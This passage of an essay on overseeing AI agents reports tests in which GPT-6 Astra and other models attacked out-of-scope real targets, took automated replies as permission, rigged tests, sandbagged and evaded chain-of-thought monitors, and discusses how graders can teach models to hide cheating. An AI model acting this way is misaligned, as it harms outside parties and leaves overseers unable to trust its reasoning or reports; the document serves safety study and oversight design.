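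These results are compatible because each measures how a model responds to a particular temptation. OpenAI planted two services close to the assigned problem, while AISI simulated a wider internet with developers and open-source projects. OpenAI says it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when training Astra on other tasks, and Astra may recognise a nearby shortcut as cheating more readily than a long operation that looks like part of the job.

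The two tests also count different things. OpenAI counted substantial attacks on the planted target, whereas AISI's headline figure counts attacks the model completed. A more capable model could score worse on AISI's measure because it completes more of the attacks it attempts. That could explain part of the gap between Astra and Sol, but nobody has published the comparison that would settle it.

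The wording of instructions also affects whether agents stay within limits. In AISI's early results, printed in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, the rate fell thirtyfold, to two of 500 runs. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Claude Code's classifier makes a similar mistake about consent. Code that records approval as a yes or no for one specific action, and accepts it only from a person, leaves less to interpretation.

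Neither test can guarantee how Astra will behave elsewhere. OpenAI's result of zero only limits how high the true rate could be, and OpenAI warns that it provides limited evidence about other tasks. AISI's 29.2% isn't a forecast either, because Astra often suspected that its surroundings were simulated, and it is unclear how much this affected its behaviour. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's own tests aren't substantial evidence either way.

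A simulation based on OpenAI's internal coding work is closer to normal use. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 higher-severity flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. This is an improvement, but a company that ran a million such tasks at Astra's rate would still get more than 600 flags.

### Limits that people set up wrongly

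External limits also failed in 2026, sometimes because people were wrong about where the limits were. Anthropic's models gained access to the systems of three organisations after a configuration error left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet.

AISI had an incident of its own in July, while comparing seven models over 122 runs. It documented 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access but meant them to attack only the simulated network. According to OpenAI's account, nobody had told them explicitly how they could and couldn't use the internet. Neither the network nor the instructions fully expressed the limit the testers intended.

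In a later AISI exercise, a setup error gave GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, more access to a simulated company's internal systems than intended (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). This time the models had no internet access, so the mistake in one limit didn't expose anyone outside the exercise.

A guarantee about a rule therefore holds only if someone installed the right rule, so developers need to test the installation separately. For example, before each run they can try to reach a forbidden address from inside the sandbox and stop if the connection succeeds. An engineer can then close the connection and confirm that it is closed. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained. AISI also warns that sandboxes may become less reliable as models get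 better at escaping them, so even a correct configuration needs repeated testing.

### Which agent actions a checker can judge

The driving case has four requirements: a proposal the checker can inspect, a rule someone can write down, reliable information, and something safe to do after a refusal. The table applies them to common agent actions.

| Action | Proposal | Rule | Information | After a refusal |
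|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Payee and amount | Approved payees, spending limits | Good, if the shop or company keeps accurate records | Hold the payment and ask |
| File deletion | Clear from a dedicated tool, often unclear from a shell | Protected folders, no deletion without a backup | Fair, though ownership may be uncertain | Keep the file |
| Code change | Exact list of edited lines | Tests must pass, a person approves release | Partial, since tests miss many faults | Leave it out of the released version |
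| Persuasive writing | Full text | No precise rule for manipulation | Poor, because the effect depends on the reader | Hold the draft |

Rules for payments are the closest equivalent to Waymo's stopping-distance calculation. A few fields describe a payment, and companies already know how to write spending rules because they needed them for human employees. A late payment may cost something, but usually much less than a stolen one.

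Developers can avoid much of the judgement about file deletion by making it reversible. If "delete" moves a file to a folder that the agent can't empty, a wrong decision takes a few minutes to undo. Auto mode uses the same idea when it allows edits inside a project without consulting the classifier. Reversibility doesn't help with data that has left the company, because nobody can recall it.

A checker can confirm that an agent edited only permitted files and that the tests pass, but it can't confirm in general that the new code has no security flaw.

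For persuasive writing, a rule could cap the number of recipients or require a source for every factual claim. But a letter can frighten an elderly customer into buying insurance without containing a false statement, and the same letter may be useful to her neighbour. CaMeL could ensure that the letter goes only to the right address. A classifier could estimate whether the letter is manipulative, but its error rate would depend on whose judgements it was trained on.

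## Readable plans and reasoning: what overseers could no longer check

Nobody can write a precise rule for whether a letter is manipulative, or whether a research report has weighed its evidence fairly. An overseer who can't judge such work from the result can still look at how the agent produced it, if the steps are visible. A scripted agent's steps are visible because a developer wrote them. Once the model is trained to do the task without the script, the overseer has to rely on whatever the model writes down.

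### Judging the steps instead of the result

In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for building AI systems through process supervision, which divides a task into steps that people can understand and trains or checks each one directly. They worked at Ought, a research organisation building Elicit, an assistant for reviewing scientific literature. They contrasted process supervision with outcome supervision, which trains a whole system on its final result, as in the museum example, where a run scored 1 if it answered 1911.

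One of their examples is the question of whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The system clarifies the question and lists candidate papers. It checks whether each study covered similar people, was a randomised trial, and had an acceptable risk of bias. It discards the papers that fail and summarises the rest. A reviewer doesn't need to know the true effect of iron to see that the system accepted a study with no control group.

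This matters most when there is no outcome to train on. Nobody can score a 30-year forecast of a vaccine's effects for 30 years, but a company can measure within minutes whether a post kept someone reading. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted AI to help with both kinds of problem. They also worried that a system trained on a measure of success would eventually learn to game it, for example by misleading the people or sensors that produce the measure.

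Dividing a system into stages isn't enough to prevent this. MuZero, a program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi, has separate networks to represent the position, predict how a move changes it, and suggest moves and estimate who is winning. Training adjusts all three together, so the network that seems to model the game may not do so in a form people can interpret. A stage keeps its intended meaning only if something besides the final result constrains it.

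Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that developers can almost always improve any single measure by training end to end. They hope a system built from readable parts could reject changes that make any part's role less clear. A commenter on Ought's post doubted that anyone would add such a safeguard under pressure to improve results. Another comment suggests people might do better to spend their limited time specifying the outcome. That is reasonable for coding, where tests can score much of the work, but it doesn't help with the 30-year forecast.

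### Plans in plain language

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, makes a stronger claim for scaffolds. The agents it describes keep their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences in files, and the surrounding code feeds those sentences to the model. Park and colleagues ran agents of this kind in a simulated town. One of them, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking for votes. An observer could read his file to find out what he would do next.

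Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this avoids some badly chosen rewards. In a well-known case, a program learning to play a boat-racing game got points for hitting targets along the course, and it ended up circling in a lagoon to hit the same ones over and over. A person can tell a language agent to win the race instead. The two also argue that a plan to seize power would be visible, so even a less capable AI could detect it and stop the agent.

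They illustrate the possible effect with estimates by Joseph Carlsmith:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

The first factor is the chance that safe general AI is much harder to build than equally capable unsafe AI. The others are the chances that some systems then seek power, that this permanently disempowers humanity, and that the result counts as an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third factors by ten and halve the second, which lowers the estimated risk from 10% to about 0.05%. With milder reductions they get 1.9%, almost 40 times as high. Because both results rest on assumed reductions, they illustrate how much readable plans might lower the risk but aren't evidence that such plans do lower it.

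Some of the paper's other assumptions are less plausible now. It assumes that the model doesn't know it is running an agent, and so has no reason to answer misleadingly. It also assumes that the model could pursue a secret plan over time only by writing it into the agent's memory, where people would see it. Developers now train models to work as agents, and in the ARC-AGI-3 tests one scaffold carried reasoning that the testers couldn't see from one call to the next. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks also brings back the problem of badly chosen rewards. The argument is still fairly good for the agents the paper describes, but they are a different kind of agent from a plain loop around a trained model.

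### Six things an overseer may want to do

The case for separate stages rests on several benefits. Each depends on a different feature of the system, so a developer can lose some and keep others.

| What the overseer does | What it requires | In a plain loop with a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a plan before the agent carries it out | A written plan that the system has to follow | The model may write a plan but can depart from it |
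| Locates a fault | Intermediate results that someone can judge | Tool calls help, and reasoning helps if it is complete |
| Corrects one part | A change that leaves the other parts alone | Retraining changes weights that other skills share |
| Tests a part alone | A defined input and a standard for the output | Possible for tools, rarely for planning |
| Replaces a part | A stable interface | Possible for tools or the whole model, not for its planning alone |
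| Keeps a record for audit | A log that the agent can't edit | Code can log every action, but not always the reason |

Suppose the review of iron supplements wrongly recommends them. In the staged system, a reviewer can open the list of accepted papers and see that the filter let through a study without a control group. The developer can run the filter on 200 papers that experts have labelled, replace it with a better one, and test it again without changing the search. In a plain loop, the reviewer can still see which papers the agent opened, and may find a sentence in its reasoning that dismisses the missing control group. But there is no separate filter to test, and correcting the habit means retraining the model, with the same risk of side effects as correcting rolling stops in a learned driver.

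Reading a plan in advance is useful only if the agent has to follow it. CaMeL's interpreter runs exactly the program that the privileged model wrote, while a coding agent may abandon its to-do list after the first error message, often for good reason. A record of the agent's actions is the easiest benefit to keep, because ordinary code can log each tool call whatever happens inside the model. Ordinary code can also enforce limits on those calls.

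### Can separable systems compete?

These benefits matter little if nobody uses the systems that offer them. A commenter on the online version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper raised this worry about their agents, and Gwern Branwen had already developed it at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen was answering Holden Karnofsky's proposal to build AI as a tool, like Google Maps, that calculates the best action and shows it to a person. An agent would also carry out the action. Karnofsky pointed out that in most software, programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out.

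Branwen's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the time that the improved part takes, and *s* is how many times faster it becomes. If a human reviewer accounts for half the time, making the AI ten times faster speeds up the whole process by only 1.8 times, and no improvement in the AI can more than double the overall speed. Keeping the reviewer therefore sacrifices more speed as the AI improves. Reviewers may also stop improving the results. In chess played by teams of people and computers, human mistakes increasingly decided games from around 2007.

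Branwen also argues that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and what to try next. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so if the best agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, it should do at least as well as the best tool.

This argument is about whether an AI acts, not whether it has separate stages, so it applies only partly to scaffolding. One large network could in principle imitate any pipeline, but in the distillation experiments small models often failed to learn what their scaffolds did. The point about speed applies better, since a person who reads each plan adds delay, but it matters little for a check that takes a few milliseconds or a log that nobody reads until something goes wrong. Branwen also accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents.

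Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects systems built from specialised parts to remain competitive. He asks what it would mean to train a single system end to end on witty conversation, driving and AI research, and what inputs and objective would teach it all three well. Developers can test a part thoroughly, reuse it elsewhere and spread its cost. A part with broad experience may also do a narrow job better. Children rarely chase balls on roads but often do in playgrounds, so a model of human behaviour trained on data from both should serve a self-driving car better than one trained only on data from roads.

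In an update to *Reframing Superintelligence* four years later, Drexler wrote that language models show how one system can have broad abilities, which "significantly (but not decisively)" weakens his argument that a single general agent would be too complex. He also thought such agents might be easier to build than he had expected. But he saw developers combining models and tools into chains, much as he had predicted. He still considered a single powerful agent riskier than an equally capable system of specialised ones.

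Both were partly right. A single model now plans, codes and searches, but the sandbox, the tools and often a checker are still separate. Drexler wanted a shared part to supply broad experience. That experience now tends to come from pretraining, and Waymo draws on it through a model trained using Gemini.

### Reading a model's reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it acts, that text, called a chain of thought, can partly replace readable stages. A monitor, usually another model, can read it for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. The team includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

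*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises the case for monitoring models' written reasoning. Today's models reason in ordinary language, and on hard enough tasks they can't reach the answer without writing out some of the steps. On easy tasks they may need no written steps, so a monitor may find nothing to read. The opportunity to monitor reasoning is fragile because a change in training rewards or model design could remove it.

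Reasoning is monitorable if it contains enough for a monitor to notice a problem, even if it isn't faithful, meaning an accurate account of what caused the answer. The same paper proposes two measures that a general-purpose language model can score cheaply. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains the steps needed to reach the answer. "The invoice looks fine, so I'll pay it" is legible but leaves out almost all the steps needed to reach that decision.

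Early measurements were fairly encouraging. According to a secondhand summary by Winsome Marketing, an OpenAI paper with 13 evaluations found leading models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". The paper also found that monitors did substantially better with access to the models' reasoning than with their actions alone.

### Why a grader should not see the reasoning

Punishing a model during training for cheating that its reasoning reveals can make the reasoning less informative. Suppose a coding model tries to fix the same bug four times, and an automated grader gives a reward of 1 if the tests pass. One version of the grader also reads the reasoning and gives 0 if it mentions cheating. The advantages follow the formula from the museum example.

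| Run | Advantage if the grader reads the reasoning | Advantage if it sees only the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug | +1 | +0.58 |
| Tries honestly and fails | −1 | −1.73 |
| Rigs the tests and writes that it is doing so | −1 | +0.58 |
| Rigs the tests without mentioning it | +1 | +0.58 |

A grader that reads the model's reasoning penalizes cheating if the reasoning mentions it and rewards it otherwise, so training teaches the model to leave cheating out of its reasoning. A grader that doesn't read the reasoning rewards both equally. This still reinforces cheating, but it doesn't teach the model to hide it, so a separate monitor can still find the cheating and the developer can fix the tests.

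When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it said that it could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users if the text was to remain useful for monitoring. Training can still affect the reasoning when graders don't see it, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the final answer, and a habit learned in one may spread to the other. A reward for finishing quickly may also favour shorthand that people find hard to follow.

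### GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI calls preserving this kind of monitoring a core goal of its research, but reported in September 2026 that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card reports significantly lower monitorability across most output lengths. Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model is better at controlling what it writes there. Forkast reports that OpenAI's score for this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. It describes the rise as an improvement, but reasoning that a model can control gives overseers weaker evidence of what the model is doing.

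When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade the monitors, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. However, *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes a passage from the system card showing that results on the standard evaluations also declined.

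A model may receive fewer flags because it behaves better or because its misbehaviour is harder to detect, and the two are difficult to separate. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73. If the system that raises the flags relies partly on the models' reasoning, it may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. Suppose it caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, or 73 of about 81 cases. If Astra misbehaved just as often, the system caught only about 42% of its cases. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, but the raw count may overstate it.

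A model's design may also affect how much of its reasoning overseers can read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers Astra's reported use of a looped transformer, which runs its data through the same layers several times before writing the next token. Fifty layers used four times give the model the depth of 200, so it can do more computation before writing each word. Several safety experts told Fortune they were alarmed less by any effect on Astra itself than by the precedent, which other companies might follow until nobody can read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Both men co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues.

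### What readable text leaves out

Even when overseers can read all of a model's reasoning, it can omit the real cause of the answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models questions with a hint, such as "I think the answer is (B)". GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that GPT-4 didn't make this mistake when they tried similar prompts, and that agents would not receive biased prompts. Their informal test is some evidence about GPT-4, but the second point is weak because a customer can give a refund agent a biased prompt by writing "your colleague already promised me the full amount".

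Scripted agents have a similar gap inside each model call. Line 6 of the refund script prompts the model for whether a refund is due, and the log may contain only "no". The reviewer knows the model's input and the question, but not why the answer was no. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept this, and compare it to how people explain each other's actions by reasons although nobody can read the neurons involved. The script does limit the damage, because line 6 cannot send money.

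Boundaries between stages also create faults. If five stages each pass on the right result 98% of the time, and no later stage corrects an earlier one, the final result is right only about 90% of the time. Drexler warns that stable, well-tested parts can behave in unexpected ways together, and calls for more study of when this happens. Waymo's school-bus failures fit his warning, because they followed a change to a different part of the software, so tests of the faulty feature alone could easily have missed them.

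### Possible substitutes

A developer can train a model to produce structured outputs alongside its actions, as Waymo and Tesla do. These outputs are most informative when another part of the system depends on them, as Waymo's safety checks do. Nothing in a Tesla depends on the network's natural-language explanations, so an explanation could be wrong without affecting the driving.

A format learned in training can also mislead reviewers. The model that Zhao and colleagues trained to predict criminal charges kept citing past cases without the scaffold that had retrieved them, so its output looked as easy to audit as before. A citation helps a reviewer only if something outside the model confirms that the case exists and supports the claim.

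If models stop reasoning in readable language, developers could train another model to translate their reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests this, but a fluent translation may still be wrong. Developers could check whether it helps them predict the model's next action, though this check would be least informative about rare behaviour, which they most need to catch. The paper also suggests testing what a model can do without written reasoning. If the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing out its steps, a monitor that reads those steps covers the most serious cases.

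Interpretability researchers try to read the model's internal numbers directly, which could work even when the written reasoning leaves out relevant information. One obstacle is that a single artificial neuron may store information about unrelated things, such as dogs and cars. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite a 2022 method by Burns and colleagues for probing what a model internally treats as true, and expect such methods to make deception harder as they improve. Such a probe would still make errors, as Claude Code's classifier does, and developers would have to measure its error rate again for each new model.

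OpenAI says its results on Astra show the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. For now, it monitors all of Astra's tool use in outside deployments, which takes significant computing power. An unauthorised payment appears in the tool calls even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. But if a model deliberately leaves inconvenient studies out of a report, its tool calls may be only ordinary searches, and a monitor may be able to tell that the omission was deliberate only from the reasoning.
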